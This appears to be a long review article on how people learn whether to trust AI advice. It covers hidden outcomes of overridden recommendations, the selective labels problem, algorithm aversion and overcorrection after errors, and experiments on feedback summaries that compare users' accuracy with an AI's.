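Someone who has a bad first meal at a good restaurant may never go back, and so never learn that it is good, while someone who has a lucky first meal at a bad restaurant goes back and finds out. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) explains that people are therefore less likely to correct a belief that is too negative than one that is too positive. Jerker Denrell and James March named the effect in 2001 after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too.

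The effect can occur even if people don't dislike algorithms. Suppose users who are right 70% of the time try an AI on five cases and drop it if its record is below 70%. An AI that is right 80% of the time will get three or fewer cases right for 26% of these users, who will drop it even though it is more accurate than they are. An AI that is right only 60% of the time will pass the test with 34% of users. But those users keep seeing results, and over the next 50 cases its record will be below 70% for about nine in ten of them. Users who dropped the better AI see no further results that could correct their mistake. If people also overreact to the errors they see, as research on algorithm aversion suggests, they will drop the AI even sooner.

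*On the relative importance of the hot stove effect and the tendency to rely on small samples* reports an experiment in which people chose between simple gambles hundreds of times and saw the result of each choice immediately. The hot stove effect was stronger than earlier research had suggested.

People who ignore an AI's advice, though, can sometimes still learn whether it was right. A farmer who no longer acts on an AI's rain forecasts but still sees them can compare them with the weather. She loses that evidence if she switches the AI off. Evidence is also lost when overriding the AI hides the outcome, for example because a patient then has no biopsy.

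People can also gather more evidence when they are trying to learn. In two experiments in *Living and Learning* (2012), participants recruited job applicants about whom they initially held incorrect beliefs. They hired more applicants, saw a more representative set of results and revised their beliefs when the goal was to learn, but kept their incorrect beliefs when it was to perform well. An employer might get a similar benefit by telling staff to treat their first weeks with an AI as a test period, although this is a guess based on experiments on hiring.

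### Mistaking the visible cases for all cases

Other people make no assumption about the missing results and leave them out. Esponda and Vespa (2018), in *Endogenous sample selection*, studied this with 134 people who each played 100 rounds. In every round, the participant recommended that a company invest in either a risky project, which paid 5 points if good and 1 if bad, or a safe one with a known payoff. Two computers also made recommendations, and the company followed the majority. Participants saw the computers' recommendations only after making their own, and learned whether the risky project was good only if the company invested in it.

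Just 25% of the risky projects were good. For about half of the participants, the computers had some skill. They recommended every good project, and each computer also recommended a third of the bad ones. Over 100 rounds, this would lead to the following:

| Risky project | Computers' recommendations | Rounds | Does the company invest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Both in favor | 25 | Always |
| Bad | Both in favor | 8 | Always |
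| Bad | Split | 33 | Only if the participant is in favor |
| Bad | Both against | 33 | Never |

Someone who favors the risky project in a third of the split rounds will see 25 good projects and about 19 bad ones, so 56% of the projects they see are good. Participants saw the same percentage on average. When Esponda and Vespa asked them how many risky projects were good overall, they estimated 48%, nearly twice the true rate. For the other participants, the computers made recommendations at random, so the projects they saw were representative, and their average estimate was 31%.

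The participant's recommendation mattered only when the computers disagreed, and in those rounds the risky project was always bad, so the best strategy was always to recommend the safe one. Participants could have discovered this by looking only at those rounds in the history on their screens. But on average they estimated that the risky project was good in 45% of the rounds their own recommendation decided, and only three people correctly explained the best strategy. They did react four or five times as strongly to results from those rounds as to results from others, which reduced the mistake but didn't eliminate it.

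Not everyone makes this mistake. In the experiments in *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017), some people fully corrected for the information they hadn't seen, while many others stated exactly the beliefs they would hold if it didn't exist.

An AI's visible record can mislead a user in much the same way. Consider the doctor who is 85% accurate, has a 90% accurate AI and follows it whenever they disagree. If 30% of patients have cancer, the AI recommends 34 biopsies per 100 patients, and 27 of them (79%) find cancer. But the doctor also suspected cancer in 24 of those 34 patients, and 23 of the 24 had it. Of the 10 patients in whom only the AI suspected cancer, about 4 had it. The next time only the AI suspects cancer, she needs that 40% figure, and she will know it only if she has counted disagreements separately.

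### Which mistake AI users are likely to make

Leaving out missing results can make an AI look better than it is, while filling them in by assuming the doctor was right can make it look worse. Suppose an AI recommends biopsies for 100 patients, 40 of whom have cancer, so 40% of its recommendations are correct. The doctor follows 60 of the recommendations and finds 30 cancers. The other 10 cancers are among the 40 patients she sends home without a biopsy. Leaving those 40 patients out makes the AI appear to be right 50% of the time (30 of 60), and counting them all as cancer-free makes it appear to be right 30% of the time (30 of 100).

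| How the doctor counts the 40 overrides | How often the AI seems right | How often her overrides seem right |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly, if she could see the results | 40 of 100 (40%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| She leaves them out | 30 of 60 (50%) | No record |
| She assumes she was right every time | 30 of 100 (30%) | 40 of 40 (100%) |

For someone who overrides an AI, the more likely mistake seems to be filling in the missing outcome with the one they expected. The people in Elwin's experiment had judged each company themselves, so they had an expectation to store in place of the outcome. Esponda and Vespa's participants knew nothing about the particular project, so they had little to fill in a missing outcome with.

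None of these experiments gave people advice from an AI and then hid the results of their overrides, so the evidence on this point is indirect. Esponda and Vespa's experiment comes closest, but participants couldn't use the computers' recommendations when deciding. Berger and colleagues found that few experiments show AI users any outcomes.

### The same gap in an organization's records

An organization that records every recommendation and decision still lacks the outcomes of cases where someone overrode the recommendation. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. In the example above, the clinic's records show cancer in 50% of the patients for whom the doctor followed the recommendation. The clinic shouldn't assume the same rate among the patients she sent home, because she chose whom to send home. The true rate in that group is 25%.

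Statisticians can adjust for anything in the records, such as the patient's age or the size of the mole, but not for what the doctor noticed and didn't write down. Two patients with identical records may have moles that felt different to the touch, and this may be why the doctor biopsied only one of them.

A child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides a real example. Its workers decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that displays a risk score from 1 to 20 and labels some high-risk calls "mandatory" investigations, although a worker can still close one with a supervisor's approval. A technical fault made the tool use wrong values for some inputs, so some of the scores it displayed were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores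 with recalculated ones, using data on 11,802 referrals.

Workers often did not follow scores that were wrong. They investigated 66% of all calls labeled mandatory, but 57% of those mislabeled as mandatory. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% if the score should have been higher and about 30% otherwise. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still look up the original records and had experience deciding without a score. This suggests that workers caught errors by using other information about the family, rather than by learning from past outcomes when to doubt the tool.

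After each investigation, a social worker decided whether to offer the family services. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those the tool had scored too low led to services, compared with 15% of the rest. This supports the workers' decisions to investigate the underrated calls.

There was no such evidence about the calls that workers closed. They closed 43% of the calls that were mistakenly labeled mandatory, and nobody visited those families. "Mistakenly" here means only that the tool displayed a different score from the one it should have calculated. A correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a particular child, and the study can't show how often workers closed a call about a child who was in danger.

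### Ways to recover missing outcomes

Organizations can find out more about overridden cases, but the methods differ in what they reveal and what they cost:

| Method | What it reveals | Main costs and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Random follow-up of overrides | Real results for a representative sample | Some people undergo a procedure, or receive a loan, that the decision-maker thought was a mistake |
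| Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers | The average result in cases where they differ | Cheap, but requires many cases and similar caseloads |
| Delayed proxy outcomes | Later signs of a mistake, such as a melanoma diagnosis | Cheap, but slow and incomplete |
| Expert panel | A considered opinion on each case | Takes up experts' time, and they may share the user's blind spots |
| Blind second reading | One more independent opinion | Cheaper than a panel, but less reliable |
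| Trial period of following the AI | Results for every recommendation to act | Extra errors if the AI is worse, and low-stakes cases may not resemble others |

Random follow-up gives the clearest answer. If 20% of patients whose AI advice was overridden have cancer, a random sample of 100 will usually give an estimate within 8 percentage points of the true rate. But about 80 of those patients would have a biopsy they didn't need. An organization can follow up fewer cases by concentrating on those where it has most to learn. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built a résumé-screening algorithm that favors candidates with high potential upside, including those from groups the firm knows little about. Using a large company's recruiting data, they found that the algorithm improved the quality of the candidates selected. A sample chosen this way isn't representative, so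 the organization has to record each case's chance of selection and correct for it.

Comparing decision-makers can recover some of the same information from existing records. For example, two groups of doctors might each receive 1,000 recommendations to biopsy, for similar patients. The first group follows 900 and finds 360 cancers, and the second follows 600 and finds 300. The first group's 300 extra biopsies found 60 more cancers, so about 20% of the patients whom only the second group would send home had cancer. If a biopsy is worthwhile only when the chance of cancer is at least 30%, the second group was right, on average, to override those recommendations.

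This calculation assumes that the lenient doctors would biopsy everyone the strict ones would. It also leaves out the 100 patients whom even the lenient doctors sent home. Lakkaraju and colleagues use a related method to compare an algorithm with judges. They start with the defendants whom lenient judges released and let the algorithm pick the riskiest to detain until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. They then check whether the defendants still released fail to appear or commit a crime less often than those the stricter judge released.

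Proxy outcomes are useful when they exist both for cases where people followed the AI's advice and for cases where they overrode it. The county could check whether the hotline received another call about each child, including children whose first call a worker had closed. But another call doesn't prove that the child was in danger, and often nobody calls again about a child who is. An investigation may also change the chance of another call, which makes the two groups harder to compare.

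Experts can give an opinion sooner. They should see the original evidence without the AI's recommendation or the first doctor's decision, since either could influence them. The clinic can also mix in cases with known biopsy results to measure how accurate the experts are.

Even a single blind reading can be informative. In the example with the 85% accurate doctor, the chance of cancer is 40% when only the AI flags it. If a second, equally accurate doctor also suspects cancer, the chance rises to 79%, and if not, it falls to 11%. The clinic could biopsy the patients whom the second doctor suspects of having cancer and a small random sample of the others. But two doctors with similar training will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real difference between the two groups would be smaller.

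Where errors do little harm, the simplest method may be to follow the AI for a fixed number of cases. If the AI is right 60% of the time and the user 70%, a trial of 50 cases leads to about five extra mistakes. Fixing the length in advance also makes the user less likely to drop a good AI because of a few early errors. If the user drops any AI whose record is below 70%, the chance of dropping one that is right 80% of the time falls from 26% after five cases to 3% after 50. But a lender who follows the AI's advice to reject an applicant still doesn't learn whether that applicant would have repaid, so the trial would also have to include some loans that the AI advises against.

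## Overcorrection into algorithm aversion

Users who see an AI make a mistake should usually trust it a little less. They overcorrect when they reduce their reliance on it by more than the mistake justifies. Overcorrection is one cause of algorithm aversion, but some people avoid an algorithm before they have seen it make a mistake, and others underuse a good AI because they never see the outcomes of their overrides.

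### A test for overcorrection

A user has overcorrected if, after an error, they rely on the AI less than its whole record and their own record would justify.

Suppose an AI gets 19 yes-or-no cases right in a row and the 20th wrong, while the user is right 70% of the time. We can estimate the AI's accuracy by counting its successes and failures, starting with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. If the two make their errors independently, the single error has the following effect:

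| | After 19 right answers | After the error |
|---|---|---|
| AI's expected accuracy | 95% | 91% |
| Chance that the AI is really less accurate than the user | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 180 |
| Share of disagreements the AI can be expected to win | 90% | 81% |

A user who can't tell good advice from bad should still follow the AI in every disagreement. If the error led them to follow it in only half of their disagreements, they would get about ten more cases wrong in every 100.

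The same error could justify a large drop in reliance for a different user. Someone who is right 93% of the time should prefer the AI before the error and their own judgment after it. A large drop can also be reasonable if the next case closely resembles the one the AI got wrong.

Two common kinds of evidence don't establish overcorrection. Trust may change more after an error than after a success because people are learning normally, since errors by a good AI are more surprising. People who forgive a human expert more easily than a machine may be too harsh on the machine or too lenient with the expert.

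### Departing from a useful rule

An early experiment found that feedback could make people use a good rule less. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, showed people report cards with three grades and asked whether each student had received honors. Participants could use a rule that was right 70% of the time, which was to answer "honors" if the student had two or more As. The researchers warned some participants that most people couldn't beat 70% and that those who tried did a lot worse.

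Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) report in *Adapting to the algorithm* that most participants still departed from the rule and scored lower than if they had always followed it. Participants who received feedback departed from it more than those who didn't.

Three failures in ten cases are no reason to abandon a rule known to be right 70% of the time. Departing from the rule now and then, as with probability matching, lowers accuracy unless the person can tell when it will fail. The participants therefore relied on the rule too little. Feedback may have encouraged them to look for a better rule, and they may not have been reacting to individual failures. Liang and colleagues suggest that participants may also have trusted their own knowledge of college grades, or taken the warning as a challenge.

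### Avoiding a model after seeing it perform

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which made the term widely known, looked more directly at what happens when people see a model err. In five experiments, participants chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. Some experiments used forecasts of how well business students had done compared with their classmates, and others used forecasts of how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's for students and 90–97% larger for states.

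In four of the experiments, the researchers randomly varied what participants saw before choosing. Some made practice forecasts and saw the outcomes, some saw the model's forecasts and the outcomes, some did both, and some skipped the practice stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. That person was the participant in three experiments and an earlier participant in the other.

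In all four experiments, participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. The table shows the approximate drop for participants who saw both sets of forecasts, compared with those who never saw the model's. The figures are calculated from the reported test statistics and assume that about half of participants chose the model overall.

| Task and alternative to the model | Drop among all who saw both | Drop among those who saw the model do better |
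|---|---|---|
| Students, own forecasts | 41 points | 33 points |
| States, own forecasts (410 people) | 13 points | 10 points |
| States, own forecasts (1,036 people) | 16 points | 12 points |
| Students, another person's forecasts | 24 points | 17 points |

The 10-point drop could be due to chance, but the larger experiment with the same task found a clear effect.

The last column is the strongest evidence of overcorrection. These participants had seen the model make smaller errors than the person over 10 or 15 forecasts, so they had more reason to choose it than people who had seen nothing did. For some of the other participants, choosing their own forecasts was less clearly a mistake. In the first experiment, 29 of the 90 people who saw both sets of forecasts had done at least as well as the model during practice.

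### Falling confidence can be a correction

Some of the confidence participants lost in the model was unjustified. In the larger airline experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and expected to get 17 right themselves. The model actually got 6 right and the participants got 2. Participants who saw both sets of forecasts gave lower estimates, 16 for the model and 9 for themselves, which were closer to the truth but still far too high.

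These participants still thought the model was better than they were. On average, they estimated its typical error at 6.5 ranks and their own at 8.3. Their mistake was to become less willing to use a model they considered better. Among people who expected the model to make more perfect forecasts than they would, 63% of those who hadn't seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

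In every group that Dietvorst and colleagues asked, participants thought the model was more likely than the person to make a perfect forecast. This counts against the idea that people choose human forecasts because they hope for a perfect one. But most participants who were equally confident in both chose the person, so the model apparently had to seem clearly better before they would use it.

Self-confidence also mattered. In an experiment where all 206 participants saw both sets of forecasts, some would be paid for coming within 20 percentiles of the right answer, while others faced stricter payment rules. Those with the easier target were less likely to choose the model. They were about as confident in it as the others were, but more confident in themselves. Feedback on the AI alone wouldn't correct that kind of overconfidence.

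The experiments don't show how much of the effect comes from outcomes. No group saw the model's forecasts without learning the results, so the forecasts themselves may have put some people off, for example by differing from what those people would have predicted. Participants also chose only once between the model and the person for all their paid forecasts. Someone who refuses to hand over every decision might still take the model's advice in many cases.

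### Bad advice from machines and from people

People may react more strongly to bad advice from a machine than from a person. *Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) compared the two in a forecasting experiment. Participants did not generally use human advice more than automated advice, but after receiving bad advice, they reduced their use of the automated advisor significantly more than their use of the human one. They also felt they had much more in common with the human advisor.

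How people react to bad advice from an automated advisor may depend on which advisor they had before. In *Mortal Versus Machine* (Prahl, 2018), participants made ten forecasts with one advisor and then ten with another. They initially used an automated advisor more if it had replaced a human than if it had replaced another automated advisor, but after bad advice they used it less. An organization that replaces a human advisor with an AI might therefore see people use it readily at first, then react sharply to its first serious mistake.

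But Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, found that people reacted no more strongly to an algorithm's error than to a human expert's. They asked participants to forecast river levels and decide how high to stack sandbags. Everyone received identical advice, attributed either to an algorithm or to a human expert. The first piece of advice was very bad, and following it would have cost participants 30% of their starting money, but the next nine pieces were good.

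After the bad advice, participants' weight of advice changed by about the same amount in the algorithm and expert groups. By the last forecast, it had risen by about 0.3 more for the algorithm than for the expert. The final data included only 87 participants, so the experiment could have missed a moderate extra drop after the error, and its estimate of the later difference is imprecise.

Differences in expectations might explain why the results conflict. Leffrang and colleagues found that participants expected about as much from the algorithm as from the expert before using either. If people react to the gap between what they expect and what they get, equal expectations should lead to similar reactions, and people who expect a machine to be nearly perfect should be more disappointed by the same mistake. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require changing people's expectations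 separately from the type of advisor.

People who punish machines more than humans for mistakes may not have overcorrected, because comparing the two doesn't show whether they would have done better by relying on the machine more. Ahn and colleagues' dating experiments came closer to showing this, because participants relied less on a model after its advice misled them, even though it was usually better than they were.

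### Confidently wrong answers

An error can damage trust more when the AI displayed high confidence. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants saw 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system, each with a confidence score. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment and then learned the truth. The questions were fictional, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew.

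The system's confidence was normally a good guide to whether it was right. For some participants, however, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong despite a displayed confidence of at least 70%. These participants bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents among those who never saw such errors, and were worse at judging when the system was right.

In another experiment, Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confidently wrong answers:

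| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet after question 40 | Judgments right after question 40 | Earnings per question after the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92% | 5.3 cents |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88% | 4.8 cents |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82% | 5.0 cents |
| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90% | 4.0 cents |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86% | 3.7 cents |
| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84% | 2.9 cents |

A single error didn't clearly reduce bets, but three or more did. In the group that saw five errors, participants' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones had almost recovered by the last 20 questions, but their bets had not.

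Participants initially had good reason to distrust high confidence. Given how the researchers generated the answers, a typical participant would have seen only two or three right answers with more than 70% confidence before the five wrong ones appeared. By the end, they would have seen about 14 such right answers and five wrong ones, with the last 12 or so all right, so their bets should have recovered.

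Betting low reduced participants' expected earnings. If a wrong bet loses as much as a right one wins, someone whose judgments are right 90% of the time can expect to earn 8 cents from a 10-cent bet, but only about 4 cents from a 5.3-cent bet. Even participants who saw no confidently wrong answers bet less than this calculation would justify, so the low bets were partly due to general caution.

The researchers also tested the opposite fault, using five correct answers with low confidence scores. These reduced bets less than the confidently wrong answers did, but they reduced later earnings almost as much, to 4.2 cents per question compared with 4.0 after the confidently wrong answers. A system whose confidence scores are too low can therefore harm decisions without causing an obvious collapse in trust.

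### When experience reduces aversion

Feedback can also lead people to use an algorithm they initially avoid. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) had 143 students predict whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds. Each time, students could make their own prediction or leave it to an algorithm that was right 70% of the time. Intuitive guesses were right about half the time, but only five students consistently worked out their predictions from the data, as the algorithm did.

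Before the task began, the researchers told students how accurate the algorithm was. After each round, students saw how the price had changed, how much they had earned and how much they would have earned by always using the algorithm.

| Rounds | Share of predictions left to the algorithm |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | 25% |
| 6–10 | 42% |
| 11–15 | 46% |
| 36–40 | 51% |

Use of the algorithm doubled, even though students kept seeing it fail in about three rounds out of ten. Most of the increase came in the first 20 rounds, after which use leveled off. At the end, students still rejected the algorithm about half the time. Rejecting it and guessing instead cost a student an average of 10 cents per round, because a correct prediction paid 50 cents and the algorithm was 20 percentage points more accurate than guessing.

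The experiment had no group without feedback, so some of the increase may have come from practice or boredom. But it shows that seeing errors repeatedly doesn't always make people avoid an algorithm. The students were reluctant to use the algorithm at first and saw results that gave them reason to use it more, whereas many people in Dietvorst's experiments started with inflated expectations and had reason to lower them.

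Students could also change their minds every round, whereas a person who makes one lasting choice after a disappointment may stop collecting the evidence that would correct that choice.

### When trust starts too high

Many people start out favoring algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) is named for this preference for algorithmic over human judgment. The paper also cites contrary evidence, including people who relied on friends rather than recommender systems to choose books, movies and jokes. The preference can lead people to accept bad advice. Leffrang and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment in which nearly 80% of participants agreed with a computer system's incorrect advice on criminal law.

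In Jones and colleagues' first two experiments with language models, trust also started high. Participants who saw the outcomes were less likely to follow a model that had been wrong four times in a row, but most still followed it. Under the counting method used above, an advisor with that record has an expected accuracy of one in six. Participants should therefore have kept their own answers, so a larger fall in reliance would have been justified.

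A fall in use is therefore a poor measure of aversion on its own. In *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch (2026) surveys economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and finds that people underuse helpful AI in some settings and rely too much on deficient AI in others. Irlenbusch also points out that people may resist AI for reasons other than accuracy, such as wanting to keep control of a decision. The test for overcorrection shows only how much accuracy people lose by acting on those reasons, not whether the reasons are good.

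### Showing users their own errors

Showing users their own errors should help if they abandon an AI because they overrate themselves, but how an organization presents those errors seems to matter. Dietvorst's participants who saw both their own forecasts and the model's could compare them with the true result after every case, and they were still among the least likely to choose the model.

The students in the share-price experiment saw running totals instead, so they didn't have to remember dozens of results to find out that the algorithm would have earned them more. Liang and colleagues also made the comparison easier by telling participants that the decision aid was 70% accurate and giving them summaries of their own performance. They typically judged about 95% of easy images correctly and about 52% of hard ones. They tended to ignore the aid on easy images and use it on hard ones, as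 they should have.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of totals on overcorrection after an error. Totals are also unlikely to be enough for people who, like some of Dietvorst's participants, already believe the AI is better and still don't want to use it.

### Letting users adjust the output

People are more willing to use an imperfect model if they can change its forecasts slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), participants predicted students' percentile scores on a math test and had been told that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use the model when they had to accept all of its forecasts or none, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

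The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. In a later experiment, 47% of participants chose the model if they couldn't change it, compared with 71% if they could adjust it by 10 percentiles and 68% if they could adjust it by only 2.

In the next experiment, 818 people were assigned to use the model unchanged, adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles or adjust them freely. After learning their average error on the first ten forecasts, those who had used the model unchanged became less satisfied with the process and less confident in it. The groups that could adjust the forecasts did not, even though they were no more accurate. When participants chose a method for the next ten forecasts, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model used it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who hadn't.

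In the second round, people offered limited adjustments also made smaller errors than those offered free use of the model. Allowing limited adjustments therefore seems useful when the model is clearly better and users are likely to reject it outright.

However, users who react less to bad results will also be slower to abandon a bad AI. A limit on adjustments can also block useful corrections when users know something the AI doesn't. Dietvorst and colleagues cite supply chain research in which experts improved forecasts with their large adjustments but not with their small ones, so a tight limit would have allowed only the unhelpful adjustments.

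### Showing that the system improves

Participants in the 2015 experiments thought people were better than models at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this has more reason to forgive a person's error than a model's, because they expect the model to repeat it.

Evidence that an algorithm learns may reduce algorithm aversion. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five experiments in which 1,167 people made financial or healthcare decisions. Participants used an algorithm more when it was labeled as "learning". Leffrang and colleagues also cite research in which people who had seen an algorithm improve relied more on its advice.

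This approach is appropriate only if the system actually improves. Otherwise, a label could persuade users to dismiss errors they should take seriously. Showing the AI's accuracy before and after an update would be more informative, ideally on the kind of case it previously got wrong. If the error rate on those cases has fallen from 20% to 5%, users have good reason to give the old errors less weight.

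### Putting an error in context

Showing pooled results could keep a single error from dominating a user's opinion. In the example at the start, a screen showing "19 of the last 20 correct" next to the mistake would help the user see how little had changed. Leffrang's participants similarly saw the advisor's average error over 34 earlier periods with every forecast. This may have helped prevent an extra reaction to the algorithm's mistake, but the researchers didn't test it.

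A pooled result can still disappoint people. The participants who lost confidence in the unadjusted model had seen only an average error for ten forecasts, not the error on each one. They had no average for their own unaided forecasts, so they couldn't tell that an error of around 18 percentiles was better than they were likely to achieve alone. A pooled result is more useful for judging overcorrection when it covers both the AI and the user on the same cases.

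## Summaries of a user's own reliance and performance

When people decide whether to follow an AI's advice, they compare how good they think it is with how good they think they are. Feedback about the AI can correct only the first estimate. A user who is right 70% of the time but believes the figure is 85% will keep overruling an AI that is 80% accurate, even if they know its record well.

Outcome feedback also shows users their own mistakes, and a summary saves them from keeping count. The summary can show the user's accuracy beside the AI's, the score the user would have earned by always following the AI, or how often the user accepted wrong advice and rejected right advice.

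### Overrating oneself as a cause of underreliance

People might give AI advice too little weight because they underrate the AI or because they overrate themselves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, separated these causes in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements were true, sometimes with and sometimes without an AI's estimate of the probability. The researchers used the difference between these judgments to work out how strongly people responded to the AI's information and to their own.

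Participants changed their minds too little when they saw the AI's estimate. Compared with an ideal Bayesian, they gave the AI's information about the right weight but gave their own too much, so overconfidence in themselves explained almost all of the underreaction. Agarwal and colleagues note that earlier studies attributed this to a lack of confidence in the AI, so the cause may differ from task to task.

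People who judge their own ability accurately also gain more from AI. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, asked 732 people how likely the person in each of 160 photographs was to be over 21. Some participants had an AI's estimate for half the photographs. The researchers measured calibration as the gap between a person's average confidence and their accuracy, so someone who is 75% confident on average and right 65% of the time has a gap of 10 points.

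Caplin and colleagues found that, among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 20% more from the AI. The biggest gains went to people who were poor at the task and knew it. But people who were poor at the task tended to judge their own accuracy badly. Caplin and colleagues estimate that if everyone were well calibrated, the AI would narrow the gap between strong and weak performers by almost twice as much. They measured calibration but gave no feedback, so the experiment doesn't show that correcting people's self-assessments would produce these gains.

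### What to count

Different summaries of the same 100 cases can lead a user to different conclusions. The table shows several of these summaries for Ada, Ben and Cleo, the three users introduced at the start, who are equally accurate on their own but use the AI's advice differently.

| Summary of 100 cases | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| AI's answers right | 80 | 80 | 80 |
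| Final answers right | 75 | 78 | 83 |
| Change in score from always following the AI | +5 | +2 | −3 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Right advice rejected | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Overrides that were right | 5 of 15 | 2 of 6 | 9 of 15 |

The summary "You 70, AI 80" is accurate for all three users. It would help Ada and Ben, but it might persuade Cleo to defer to the AI, and she would then make three fewer correct decisions. Comparing the AI's score with the user's final score avoids this problem, because Cleo's final score reflects how well she chooses which of the AI's recommendations to follow.

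Ben could draw the wrong conclusion from counts of his mistakes. He accepted wrong advice eight times and rejected right advice four times, so he might conclude that he should follow the AI less. But if he followed it in only half of their disagreements, his score would fall from 78 to 75.

The record of overrides is more useful to Ben. He was right only two of the six times he overruled the AI, so on yes-or-no questions he would have done better to accept its answer. But six overrides are very few, and someone who was right half the time would do as badly as Ben about a third of the time by chance. Cleo was right in 9 of 15 overrides and has good reason to continue. If overriding the AI hides the outcome, an organization can't calculate how often overrides are right without following up some of the overridden cases.

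### Showing what the aid would have scored

Much of the research on such comparisons predates modern AI and used simple formulas as advisors. In *Determinants of Decision Rule Use in a Production Planning Task*, Davis and Kottemann (1995) offered 157 people the recommendations of a simple but powerful rule for planning production. Without further help, participants underestimated how useful the rule was, and it performed far better than they did.

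The researchers tried two remedies. They showed some participants how well they had done and how well they would have done by using the rule. They also described the rule's benefits to some participants. The comparison substantially increased how useful participants thought the rule was, how much they used it and how well they performed. The description led people to follow the rule more, but it improved performance only among those who hadn't received the comparison.

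The comparison may have worked better because it included each participant's own results. Someone who reads that a rule beats most people can assume they are an exception, but that is harder after seeing that they scored lower than the rule. However, the rule was so much better than the participants that nearly any increase in its use would have helped them. The results therefore don't show that the comparison helps people decide when not to follow a good rule.

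Liang and colleagues found much weaker effects in a task where people should sometimes have ignored the advice. Participants judged whether moving dots were drifting left or right. They could press a key and wait one second for a recommendation from an algorithm that was right 70% of the time. Participants were far better than the algorithm on easy images and far worse on hard ones, so the best strategy was to request advice for all of the hard images and none of the easy ones.

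In one experiment, 162 students completed six blocks of 80 images, half of them easy and half hard. After each block, some students saw a summary of their own accuracy on easy and hard images and the number of times they had requested advice. The summary didn't include the algorithm's score, but all the students knew the algorithm was about 70% accurate.

| Practice before the main task | Requests with summaries | Requests without summaries |
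|---|---|---|
| Easy and hard images | 27% | 21% |
| Easy images only | 15% | 24% |

With the best strategy, the figure would have been 50%. Summaries had no overall effect on requests. Requests rose among students who had practiced on both kinds of image, though this could be due to chance, and fell by a statistically significant amount among the others. Liang and colleagues suggest that students who had never practiced on hard images used the summaries to track their own improvement rather than to compare themselves with the algorithm.

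In their next experiment, all 65 students practiced on both kinds of image and saw the algorithm's score beside their own after every block. About half also read a hint that they would do better by using the algorithm on hard images. After each block, these students saw how much their score on hard images would have changed if they had always used the algorithm for them.

| | Hint and calculated loss | Scores only |
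|---|---|---|
| Requests on hard images | 56% | 47% |
| Requests on easy images | 17% | 11% |
| Accuracy on hard images | 65% | 63% |
| Accuracy on easy images | 92% | 95% |

None of these differences was reliable. Averaged over all images, the hint and calculation raised requests by about 7 points, with a margin of error of about 11, so the experiment could have missed a useful effect. But average accuracy was about 79% in both groups, because any gain on hard images came with a loss on easy ones. In an exploratory analysis, students who received the hint scored above 65% on hard images in more of the six blocks, which may mean they settled on a good strategy sooner.

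When students requested advice on a hard image, they usually took it, so they lost accuracy mainly by not asking. They already knew both scores and could have calculated the loss themselves. Davis and Kottemann's participants learned something new from the comparison, which could explain why it changed their behavior more.

### Overconfidence that survives feedback

In *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, Sieck and Arkes (2005) tested whether people would use an aid more if they became less sure of themselves. They cite an emergency room where doctors used an accurate aid for predicting heart disease with only 2.8% of patients once its use became optional. They also cite earlier research by Arkes and colleagues in which people who knew more about baseball were more confident, relied less on a useful rule, and did worse.

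In three experiments, participants imagined that they were lawyers assessing potential jurors. They predicted whether real survey respondents supported assisted suicide for the terminally ill, based on five facts about each respondent, such as age and religious attendance. They rated their confidence in each prediction and could click a button to see a statistical equation's prediction. The equation was right for 74% of respondents. Participants first judged a training set, then 60 more people without feedback.

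In the first experiment, some participants saw the correct answer after each of 120 training cases. This didn't reduce their overconfidence in the final 60 cases. Those who had feedback and access to the equation were 76% confident on average and right 65% of the time, about the same as those who had access but no feedback.

After the final cases, participants estimated how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation. The average estimate was 61% without feedback and 49% with it, while the true figure was about 25% in both groups. Feedback reduced participants' overconfidence, but their average estimate was still about twice the true figure.

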